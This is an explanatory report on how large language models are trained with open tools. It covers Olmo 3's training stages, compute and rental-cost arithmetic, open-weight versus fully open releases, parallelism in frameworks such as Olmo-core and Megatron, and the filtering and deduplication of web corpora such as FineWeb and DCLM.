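# Open training frameworks and the spread of the ability to train large AI models

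## What goes into training a large language model, and which parts are free?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Its output depends on its parameters, which are billions of numbers that start out random. During training, a cluster of chips runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

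A training framework is software that organizes the training of a model across hundreds or thousands of chips. Good frameworks are free to download, and so are text corpora of several trillion tokens and some complete recipes. A recipe is the full set of choices behind a model, from its architecture and data mixture to the order of its training stages. How much these help a newcomer depends on what else a training run needs, which is easiest to see by following one from start to finish.

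### From raw text to finished model

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 models with their data, code and logs, which makes their training easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Training starts with a corpus. The Olmo team gathered web pages, code and academic PDFs, converted the PDFs to plain text, and removed duplicates, which left a pool of about 9 trillion tokens. They drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool, repeating some of the documents they rated highly.

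Pretraining, the longest stage, trains the model only to predict the next token. The smaller model went through 5.9 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, and its parameters were adjusted once per batch, well over a million times in all. Engineers watch the loss, the model's prediction error, which normally falls fast at first and then very slowly. This stage produces a base model, which has picked up grammar, facts and some programming but may well continue a question with more questions.

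Mid-training uses the same method on a more carefully chosen set of 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the amount used in pretraining, with extra mathematics, code, question-and-answer text and worked reasoning. The Olmo team then trained the models briefly on long documents, which raised the amount of text they can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The next stage is often reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts.

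The team runs evaluations throughout this work because it has to choose between data mixtures and settings long before the final model exists. It makes most of those choices using small models, which are cheaper to train. But small models do no better than chance on many mathematics and coding tests, so the team can't use their scores to tell which mixture is better. Ettinger and colleagues solved this by measuring how well a small model predicts the text of the correct answer, which allows a finer comparison even when the model could not have produced that answer itself.

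The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished reasoning version. Post-training took about nine of those days and involved much trial and error. For supervised fine-tuning, the team spent 36 hours testing four learning rates in parallel (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model), then took about another half day to evaluate and merge the results. The team says it had to experiment because the theory of post-training is still too undeveloped to give the right settings in advance.

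### What a newcomer can download, buy or only learn

| Input | How a newcomer gets it |
|---|---|
| Training framework | Download, free |
| Pretraining text | Download, mostly free, under a patchwork of licences |
| Recipe | Download, if the developer published it; adapting it takes experiments |
| Post-training data and tasks | Download some; buy or build the rest |
| Chips | Buy or rent |
| Skilled people | Hire them, or learn by doing |
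| Money | Raise it from investors, governments or donors |

A published recipe saves a newcomer many experiments, but it fits particular models on a particular cluster. The Olmo team trained its 32-billion-parameter model with twice the peak learning rate of its 7-billion-parameter model. They call this unintuitive but note that larger batches partly make up for it. Someone training a 15-billion-parameter model could not safely infer the right value from either number and would have to run tests.

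Free data is plentiful for pretraining but scarce for post-training. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford and now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena, encountered this shortage when it moved from pretraining to post-training. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) reports that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that the open software for it is immature compared with what the leading laboratories use. Feuer writes that other young companies have worked around these gaps by buying closed datasets from brokers and hiring large engineering teams to build private software.

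Training a large model takes few people by the standards of most industries. Ettinger and colleagues list 30 core contributors. Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten in its first year at Open Athena (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*), and by the end of that year it was training a model with 535 billion parameters. But these people had already trained models at smaller scale, and newcomers can't download that experience.

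Most of the money goes to chips, and open projects often depend on donors for them. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing power for the 535-billion-parameter run, as Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Even Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), whose *Puro-2B* is a recipe for laboratories with hardly any money, thank an investment firm for the use of its chips.

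### How much computation a run takes

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation is a FLOP, and the standard estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the chips multiply each parameter by some input and add the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Then they work backwards through the model to find out how the error depends on each parameter. This takes about four more operations, because every layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and another for the signal it passes to the layer before it.

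In a dense model such as Olmo 3, every token passes through all the parameters, so the number to put into the formula is the model's total parameter count.

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many layers contain a large set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters, which are those that a single token uses.

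A model's total parameter count can be much larger than the number active for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a design that sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, plus 2 that every token shares, so only 23 billion of the 535 billion parameters are active. With 18 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 535 billion parameters would give a figure 23 times too high. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), put the run at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a slightly larger plan of 18.75 trillion tokens, which is within a few percent of what the formula gives for that many tokens.

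Calculating training time from FLOP requires the chips' actual speed, which is always lower than the speed on the data sheet. Chips sit idle while waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some of their work, such as moving data, does not count as the model's arithmetic. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the model's arithmetic per second divided by the chips' theoretical maximum. Ettinger and colleagues report an MFU of about 43% for the smaller Olmo 3 model and 41% for the larger.

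Take a model of 7 billion parameters and a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, which is close to the smaller Olmo 3:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. At an MFU of 40% it does 4 × 10¹⁴, so one chip would need about 630 million seconds, or 175,000 hours, for the job. That is 175,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. A machine with eight such chips would take two and a half years, and 512 chips would take about two weeks.

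Renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the run would cost about $516,000.

That figure is uncertain, partly because rental prices depend on the measure used. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate at $3.53, so the same run could cost between $480,000 and $618,000. Prices also change a lot over time. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, with short-term capacity sold out. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut of supply, so the rise may not last.

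The time estimate is also a bit low. The smaller Olmo 3 model processed 7,700 tokens per second on each chip. At that rate, 6 trillion tokens take about 216,000 GPU-hours, nearly a quarter more than the formula gave, which raises the cost to about $640,000. Most of the gap probably comes from the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The rule of six leaves out attention's arithmetic, which is not negligible in a model this small with passages of 8,000 tokens.

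Real training runs also take longer than their measured speed implies. At its measured speed, the larger Olmo 3 model should have finished its main pretraining stage in about 780,000 GPU-hours. The dates and chip counts in Ettinger and colleagues' account imply about 977,000, which they say includes every crash and restart and other engineering problems that slowed the cluster. They put the cost of the whole 56 days at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. At the November 2026 price, it would be about $4.1 million.

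A figure of this kind also covers only the successful run. Luo and colleagues are unusually careful to list what theirs leaves out: collecting and preparing the data, test runs on small models, failed and exploratory runs, post-training, evaluation, storage, networking and salaries. A laboratory that budgeted $516,000 for its first 7-billion-parameter model would run out of money long before the model was finished.

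### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

"Open" means several things in this field, and the word causes a lot of confusion. Luo and colleagues distinguish three levels.

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families are closed. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a current example.

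An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run on their own machines. A recent example is Ripple-65B Preview, which the startup Ricursive Intelligence released in November 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Ex-Googlers' new Apache 2.0 model Ripple-65B Preview*. Developers of open-weight models generally don't release the exact training data or the order in which the model was trained on it.

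A fully open model comes with its weights, data, training code, settings and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training). Luo and colleagues call roughly the same thing "open-recipe". A current example is Marin's Snowball, an MoE model with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active. Feuer writes that everything needed to reproduce it is public.

People most often misjudge the middle level. A downloaded open-weight model is very valuable because somebody else has already paid for the computation used to train it. The holder can run it, study it, fine-tune it for a new purpose or use it to write training text for another model, which is enough for many purposes, good and bad.

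Having a model's weights does not enable someone to make such a model. There is no known way to work back from the weights to the corpus, the proportions of the data mixture, the learning rate schedule or the experiments that the developer tried and dropped. Usually they cannot even resume pretraining where the developer stopped, because that requires the complete training state, which includes running averages that the training software keeps for each parameter. Luo and colleagues note that open-weight releases generally omit this state. Some developers also withhold the base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no public base version, so outsiders have only the post-trained model.

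Without the training data, even people who only want to build on the weights can draw wrong conclusions. Ettinger and colleagues describe how this has happened in research on reinforcement learning. If a model's mid-training data contained benchmark questions, further training may bring out answers the model has already memorized, and rewards unrelated to correctness can then raise the score as much as rewards for correct answers do. A researcher who has only the weights cannot check the data for those questions.

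Researchers can inspect how a fully open model was trained. In principle, they could also repeat the training, but for the larger Olmo 3 model they would still need a thousand H100s for most of two months and people who know what to do when the run crashes.

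## How do open training frameworks work?

A training run repeats a short sequence of operations, called a step, until the model has processed the planned amount of text. For a small model on one chip, a competent programmer can write the code for a step in an afternoon. Writing it becomes hard when the model and the text have to be split across hundreds of chips, which is the problem a training framework solves.

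### One training step

First the framework loads a batch. Before training, developers convert their corpus to tokens, which they store as numbers in long files. The framework cuts passages of a fixed length from these files in random order and gives each chip different ones. With 512 chips, a batch of 4 million tokens is one passage of about 8,000 tokens per chip. The framework also records its place in the files so that a run restarted after a crash doesn't repeat text it has already used.

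In the forward pass, each chip runs its passage through the model's layers in order, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token at every position. The loss is the average of −ln p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that gives 100,000 possible tokens equal probability has a loss of about 11.5. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 14%. The chip keeps each layer's intermediate results, called activations, because the next stage needs them.

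The backward pass runs from the loss back to the first layer and computes each parameter's gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. PyTorch, a free library that Meta started and that most open frameworks use, works out the backward pass from the code of the forward pass, so nobody has to write it by hand. If a chip's share of the batch is too big for its memory, the chip handles it in several pieces, called microbatches, and adds up the gradients.

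Each chip now has gradients from only its own passages. The chips exchange them over the network and take the average, so every copy of the model makes the same adjustment.

Then the optimizer changes the parameters. The most common one is AdamW. For a parameter w with gradient g, it does this (leaving out a correction that matters only in the first steps, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

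m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v makes adjustments similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients. η is the learning rate, and λ pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings of one pretraining run at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2): β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.00003. With those values, m mostly reflects the last 10 steps and v the last 20. The team also capped the overall size of the gradient to limit how much one unusual batch could change the model.

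The framework periodically saves a checkpoint containing the parameters, m, v and the position in the data. When a chip fails, the run usually stops, and the engineers restart it from the latest checkpoint and lose the work done since. If the checkpoint files follow the way one cluster divided the model, the run can resume only on the same arrangement of chips. Olmo-core, Ai2's framework, instead labels each saved piece with its place in the whole model, so a team that loses a few machines can resume on a different layout.

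### Why one chip is not enough

A parameter takes much more memory during training than in the finished model. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter with a common choice of number formats: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 4 each for m and v. The precise copy is necessary because the 2-byte format holds only two or three significant digits, so if a step changes a parameter by less than about 0.2%, rounding erases the change.

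For a model with 7 billion parameters:

16 bytes × 7 billion = 112 GB

The model needs 112 GB of memory before counting activations, so it does not fit on an H100, which has 80 GB. Splitting the 112 GB evenly over eight chips puts 14 GB on each.

The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is a convention, and the actual number depends on the training recipe. Tao and colleagues store gradients in 4 bytes, which raises the total to 18 bytes per parameter, or 126 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average where AdamW keeps two, which lowers the total to about 12 bytes for each parameter it handles. The startup Arcee used Muon for all three models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the largest of which has 400 billion parameters. Even at 12 bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 84 GB.

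Activations also take up memory. In a test on four Nvidia B300 chips, Tao and colleagues measured peak memory use of 103 GiB per chip, of which about 41 GiB was activations and other temporary data. Frameworks can reduce this by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. In the same test, this cut the temporary data to about 15 GiB but made training 21% slower, so recomputation is better left off when the model already fits in memory.

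### Ways to split the work

Data parallelism splits the training text among chips, each of which holds the complete model and exchanges gradients with the others once per step. With the usual method of averaging gradients, each chip sends nearly two full sets of them per step, or about 28 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model with 2-byte gradients.

The time needed to exchange 28 GB depends on the connection between the chips. In the cluster that Wojdyla describes, NVLink connects chips in the same rack and carries 900 GB per second per chip in each direction, while InfiniBand connects the racks and carries 50 GB per second. The exchange would take about 0.03 seconds over NVLink and 0.56 seconds over InfiniBand. On 512 H100s, at the speed the Olmo team measured for its smaller model, the arithmetic for a batch of 4 million tokens takes about one second. If a framework waited for the arithmetic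 to finish before starting the exchange, InfiniBand would make every step more than 50% longer. Frameworks avoid much of this delay by sending the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still working on the earlier ones.

Plain data parallelism doesn't reduce the memory each chip needs, because every chip still holds a full copy of the parameters, gradients and optimizer data. Sharding reduces it by splitting some or all of this data across the chips. The framework can split just the optimizer's data (the precise copy of the weights, plus m and v), which a chip needs only at the end of the step. It can also split the parameters and gradients, which PyTorch calls fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Each chip then permanently stores only its own slice, collects a layer's full weights from the other chips just before using them, and deletes them afterwards.

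| How eight chips store a 7-billion-parameter model | Memory per chip, without activations |
|---|---|
| Every chip holds everything | 112 GB |
| Optimizer data split, parameters and gradients copied | 38.5 GB |
| Everything split (FSDP) | 14 GB, plus the layer in use |

This memory saving increases network traffic. Under FSDP, the chips collect the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then combine gradients, which makes about three model-sized transfers instead of two. If a step has several microbatches, the chips must collect the weights again for each one. The trade-off is usually worthwhile for a dense model, because every parameter a chip fetches is used for every token.

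Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices within a layer across several chips. Each chip multiplies by its part of the matrix, and the chips must add up their partial results before any of them can continue. In the standard design, this happens four times per layer for each microbatch, or 128 times in a model with 32 layers. The chips have little other work to do while they wait, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism within a group of chips that share fast links.

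Pipeline parallelism puts the first few layers of the model on one chip, the next few on another, and so on, with each chip passing its output to the next. Little data crosses the network, so slow links do less harm. However, chips sit idle for part of the time, because the last chip has to wait for the first microbatch to reach it and the first chip has to wait for the last gradients to come back. With p stages and n microbatches, the idle share of a simple schedule is (p − 1)/(n + p − 1). Eight stages with 8 microbatches are idle 47% of the time, while eight stages with 64 are idle about 10%. Using more microbatches therefore reduces idle time, but the batch has to be big enough to split that finely.

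Expert parallelism applies only to MoE models and divides the experts among the chips. In every MoE layer, for every microbatch, the chips send each token to whichever chips hold the experts the router picked, and those chips send back the results. Unlike the other methods, expert parallelism slows down when the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, because the other chips have to wait for the ones that hold those experts.

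Large runs combine several of these, and which combination works well depends on the model, the chips and the cables. Much of the skill in setting up a run is in choosing the combination, and frameworks differ a lot in how much of that work they do for the user.

### The main open codebases

By the early 2020s, Nvidia had published Megatron, which could split a model's matrices and layers across chips, and Microsoft had published DeepSpeed, which could do the same with the optimizer's data. EleutherAI, a collective of mostly volunteer researchers, combined the two into a framework called GPT-NeoX, which let users set the splits in a configuration file. EleutherAI then used it to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model released in February 2022, on 96 Nvidia A100 chips in 12 machines.

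The memory and communication requirements above explain the layout of that run. Each machine held one copy of the model, with every matrix split over 2 chips and the layers split into 4 stages, so the most frequent communication stayed within a machine. Only the gradients travelled between machines. Each machine had 320 GB of memory, or 40 GB per chip. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model would fill all of it, leaving no room for activations. Sharding the optimizer's data over all 12 copies reduced the memory needed from 40 GB to about 12.5 GB per chip. The team reached 117 trillion operations per second per chip, or an MFU of about 37%.

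Megatron and the code built on it are powerful but hard to change, because the splitting is written into the model's own code. Later projects mostly tried to fix that. Nanotron, from the company Hugging Face, is small enough for a newcomer to read. Hugging Face used it for *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free online book from 2025 that draws on more than 4,000 test runs on up to 512 chips to show how much overhead each kind of splitting adds. The company also used Nanotron to train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11.2 trillion tokens, which took 24 days on 384 H100s. By the rule of six, that run averaged about a quarter of the chips' theoretical speed, including all the time lost to interruptions.

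PyTorch's developers at Meta built TorchTitan. It keeps the code that splits a model across GPUs separate from the code that defines the model, so a researcher can try a new architecture without rewriting the splitting code. The developers tested it on the architectures of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, using 128 H100 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model, 256 for the 70-billion and 512 for the 405-billion. These tests measured training speed and did not produce finished models. In the 8-billion-parameter test, TorchTitan's optimizations made training 65% faster than an already tuned baseline. The developers were still adding to TorchTitan in late 2025.

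Torchtune, also from PyTorch, served people who already had a model and wanted to adapt it. It offered 21 ready-made procedures for fine-tuning and other post-training, and more than 150 people contributed code. In 2025 one of its developers, ebsmothers, announced in *The future of torchtune* that the team was immediately stopping active development, including new features, but would make critical fixes through 2025. The team was responding to the growing scale of post-training and the turn to agents and reinforcement learning, and was building a new product for this work in a separate repository. The notice does not name the product, but torchforge, a library for large-scale reinforcement learning that PyTorch announced in October 2025, fits the description.

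Torchtune ended less than two years after it started, and anyone who relies on free software of this kind faces the same risk. The code stays available for users to copy and change, but each new chip and model design needs new code, and somebody has to be paid to write it.

Olmo-core, the framework behind the Olmo models, is especially useful because it comes with the scripts of real runs. A newcomer can start from the settings Ai2 used at several model sizes. Ai2's *OLMo-core* repository lists the speeds to expect on H100s with passages of about 4,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model processes 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which is an MFU of about 42% by the rule of six. A 13-billion-parameter model processes 4,600, or about 36%. A command-line option switches most of the matrix multiplications to 8-bit numbers, which raises the two speeds to 13,000 and 5,500. These figures help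 with debugging, because someone who gets 6,000 tokens per second per chip from the 7-billion-parameter script knows that something is wrong with the cluster.

Olmo-core also runs efficiently on larger clusters. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* announcement reports that the model trained on 160 machines with eight H100s each, at an MFU of about 38%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 2024, on up to 16,000 H100s. Meta's task was harder, because communication overhead grows with scale. Still, for dense models of moderate size, the free software seems to use the hardware about as efficiently as a large company's engineers do, and a newcomer would gain little from a secret framework.

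### Olmo-core 3 and the problem of MoE models

This was not true of MoE models, which most of the strongest open-weight developers now build. On 1 October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3 with a redesigned system for training them. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo.

Earlier versions treated an MoE model like a dense one and used FSDP, which collects all of a layer's weights for each microbatch. If a layer has 128 experts and each token uses 4, the chips fetch the weights of all 128 experts but do only 4 experts' worth of arithmetic per token. Adding experts therefore slows training even though the work per token hardly changes. Tao and colleagues call costs that grow with the total parameter count the "capacity tax".

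In the new system, each chip keeps its assigned experts in memory for the whole step, and tokens move to the chips that hold the experts they need. The chips synchronize gradients once at the end of the step and split the optimizer's data among themselves. Very large models also use pipeline stages. Ai2 left out tensor parallelism because each expert fits on one chip and the extra traffic would compete with the tokens for the fast links.

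Tao and colleagues tested resident weights and expert parallelism separately. They first trained a 19-billion-parameter model on eight chips with expert parallelism off, and raised the batch from about 131,000 tokens to 4.2 million by adding microbatches. With resident weights, MFU rose from 25% to 41%, because the single exchange at the end of the step was spread over more work. With FSDP, it rose only from 26% to 30%, because each additional microbatch had to fetch the weights again. When they added experts, the system ran out of memory at 64 with resident weights alone. With expert parallelism as well, it reached 128 experts, or 47 billion parameters, and MFU stayed between 42% and 44%.

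Ai2's advertised 2.7-times speedup comes from this kind of small test and is measured against its own earlier MoE code. AI Founders' *Ai2's "Trillion-Parameter" MoE Stack Never Trained a Trillion-Parameter Model* (2026) reports that a 47-billion-parameter model on eight B300s processed 52,000 tokens per second per chip, up from 19,400. Ai2's announcement doesn't compare this speed with that of Megatron-Core, the current version of Nvidia's framework, though one news headline claimed a win over it. Tao and colleagues note that some of Nvidia's published speeds per chip are higher than theirs, but on different hardware and models, so nobody can yet rank the two frameworks.

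The model had about 3.2 billion active parameters, so the rule of six gives an MFU, the share of the chips' capacity used, of about 44% for the new code and 17% for the old. The old code trained MoE models inefficiently, and the new code trains them about as efficiently as Olmo-core already trained dense models. That's a big practical gain for anyone who was using Olmo-core, but a much smaller one for a team that already knew how to use Megatron well.

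Ai2 also ran a configuration with 1.2 trillion parameters, 58 billion of them active, on 512 B300s. It reached 858 trillion useful operations per second per chip, an MFU of 38%. The run did not produce a trained model, because it used random routing, in which the software assigns tokens to experts at random instead of using a router that learns where to send each one. Random routing spreads the load evenly and gives a steady speed to measure, but Tao and colleagues state that the run does not measure model quality. A version with 2.38 trillion parameters ran for nine steps, which is about ten minutes at the measured speed. The same 512 chips would need about five and a half months to train the 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, the amount planned for Marin's largest model.

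A real run would also be somewhat slower, because learned routers don't spread tokens evenly across experts. When Tao and colleagues repeated two of their smaller tests with learned routing, speed fell by about 1% in a 13-billion-parameter model that didn't use expert parallelism and by about 9% in a 41-billion-parameter model that did. They did not report this comparison at 1.2 trillion parameters.

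Developers usually discourage uneven routing with an extra term in the loss. For each expert, the standard version multiplies the share of tokens the expert receives by the average score the router gives it, then adds up the products. Tao and colleagues found that training can lower this sum by shifting the scores while the tokens stay as unevenly spread as before, or become more so. They call this "token gerrymandering". They showed it in a worked example and one real run, so it is unclear how common it is. Developers can easily check for it by counting the tokens each expert receives instead of relying on the loss term.

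The same paper reports failed experiments, which may save other teams as much time as the code. One split each microbatch in two so that tokens from one half could move while the other half computed. Perfect overlap would have made training up to 17% faster, but the actual gain was 1% because the two kinds of work slowed each other down on the chip, and Ai2 dropped the idea. Another was to store activations in the host computer's memory, which would have needed about six times the connection's bandwidth.

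A free framework doesn't always suit the cluster a team has. Open Athena's engineers wrote their own expert-parallel system for Marin's 535-billion-parameter run. Wojdyla reports an MFU of 21.5% for it, about half of what Olmo-core reached in its tests with random routing.

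## Where do open projects get their pretraining data?

Open projects get most of their pretraining data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has saved copies of a large part of the web since 2007 and lets anyone download them. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, puts the archive at about 10 petabytes. He writes that open models still get the vast majority of their pretraining text from public collections like this one, while the largest companies seem to have moved on to their own crawlers. He adds that no comparable public collection exists for post-training tasks.

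Nobody trains on the raw archive. A newcomer can clean it with free tools or download a corpus that someone else has already cleaned.

### From web pages to plain text

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl roughly every month. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites). Only about 0.7 billion of the addresses were new, so combining many crawls yields several copies of many pages.

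The first step is to extract the text from each web page. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but it contains a lot of menus and other clutter. Li, Fang and colleagues measured the effect of this clutter in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024), a benchmark for training data. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens each, changing only the extraction method. Their main score averages 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. Models trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7. Those trained on text extracted from the original HTML scored 24.1 with Resiliparse and 24.5 with Trafilatura, both free tools. The team chose Resiliparse because it runs eight times faster.

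Next, a small classifier estimates the language of each page. For an English corpus, this step discards most of the archive. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that only 28% of the tokens in a random sample passed an English filter. Simple rules then remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are very short, are repetitive or consist largely of symbols.

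Ettinger and colleagues counted the web documents left after each step in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extract text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| Apply language and rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Remove repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

### Removing duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. The software computes a hash of each document, a number that depends on the whole text, and keeps one document per hash. But changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses copies of the same article with different footers.

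Checking every pair of 12.8 billion documents for near-copies would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. MinHash avoids this by reducing each document to a short list of numbers that similar documents are likely to share.

Take the sentences "The ferry leaves the harbour at nine" and "The ferry leaves the harbour at ten". Each has six pairs of neighbouring words. They share five pairs, and there are seven different pairs in total, so their similarity is 5/7, or 71%. Now let two hash functions give every pair an arbitrary number:

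| Word pair | Sentence | Hash 1 | Hash 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry | both | 52 | 40 |
| ferry leaves | both | 17 | 75 |
| leaves the | both | 88 | 12 |
| the harbour | both | 31 | 93 |
| harbour at | both | 64 | 58 |
| at nine | first | 9 | 27 |
| at ten | second | 73 | 66 |

For each hash function, the software keeps only the smallest number in each sentence. These are 9 and 17 under hash 1, while both are 12 under hash 2. The minimums match whenever the smallest of the seven numbers belongs to a shared pair. Every pair has the same chance of getting the smallest number, so the probability of a match is 5/7, which equals the similarity. With many hash functions, the share of matching minimums is therefore a good estimate of how similar two documents are.

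Hugging Face used this method for its FineWeb corpus, with runs of five words instead of two. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe 112 hash functions divided into 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 minimums match in at least one group, which the software can find by looking up identical groups instead of comparing pairs. For documents with similarity s, the probability of this is:

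1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

That gives about 5% for documents that are 50% similar, 77% at 75%, and over 99.9% at 90%. Some teams check the candidates afterwards to avoid deleting documents that merely look alike. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a final check that counts the token changes needed to turn one document into the other.

More deduplication is not always better. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls, which left 4 trillion tokens, and the resulting model was hardly better than one trained with no deduplication. To find out why, they took a 2013 crawl that had lost about 90% of its text and trained one model on the text they had kept and another on the text they had removed. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text had more advertisements and lists of keywords. When they instead deduplicated each crawl separately,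 they kept 20 trillion tokens and got a clearly better model.

A likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online and get copied, so removing every duplicate also removes some of the extra weight that copying gives to good text. Ettinger and colleagues still removed duplicates across the whole corpus, but then repeated the best-rated documents up to seven times to restore that weight.

### What good filtering is worth

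Rules catch obvious junk but can't separate a clear explanation from a dull product page, so most recent corpora also use a trained classifier. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were examples of good text, taken from answers in an instruction-following dataset and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

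The choice of text that a classifier uses as its example of good text matters a lot. In tests, 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens scored 41.0 with this classifier and 35.7 with one that used Wikipedia. The team also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for picking training text.

For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept the pages rated 3 or higher, which total about 1.3 trillion tokens. Running the classifier took 6,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $18,000 at the November 2026 rental price.

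The FineWeb paper compares two models with 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens, one from FineWeb and the other from FineWeb-Edu, a subset filtered for educational content. Training on the subset raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Both tests cover the kind of material the filter selects. The FineWeb-Edu model was worse at predicting text from many broad web sources, and the filter had reduced the coverage of topics such as business, film and travel.

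Li and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with their own filtered corpus, DCLM-Baseline, at a larger scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 280 billion tokens from each:

| Training text | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 48.9 | 50.8% |

The difference is large, given that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. The DCLM-Baseline model also beat Meta's Llama 2 7B, which scored 45.8% after about seven times as much computation, though the two models differed in more than their training data. Anyone who downloads a good corpus can reach a given score with less computation.

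Small teams can run such comparisons too. Li and colleagues tested ten ways of choosing data and found that results at 7 billion parameters correlated at 0.84 with results at 412 million and at 0.96 with results at 1.4 billion. One run at the smallest size takes 26 H100-hours, or about $77. A thorough search takes much more compute. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 H100-hours to train over 70 models for FineWeb.

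Mohri and colleagues question whether filtering will remain useful. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, repeating the text as often as it helped. The smallest models did better with filtered text. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample, although it was full of spam and text in other languages. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the larger models.

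Open projects still have reason to filter. Filtering lets them use their computation on better text, and discarding text becomes a disadvantage only when a developer has enough computation to exhaust what is left. Extrapolating from far smaller experiments, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token pool from DCLM could overtake training on a filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 400,000 times the computation planned for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model.

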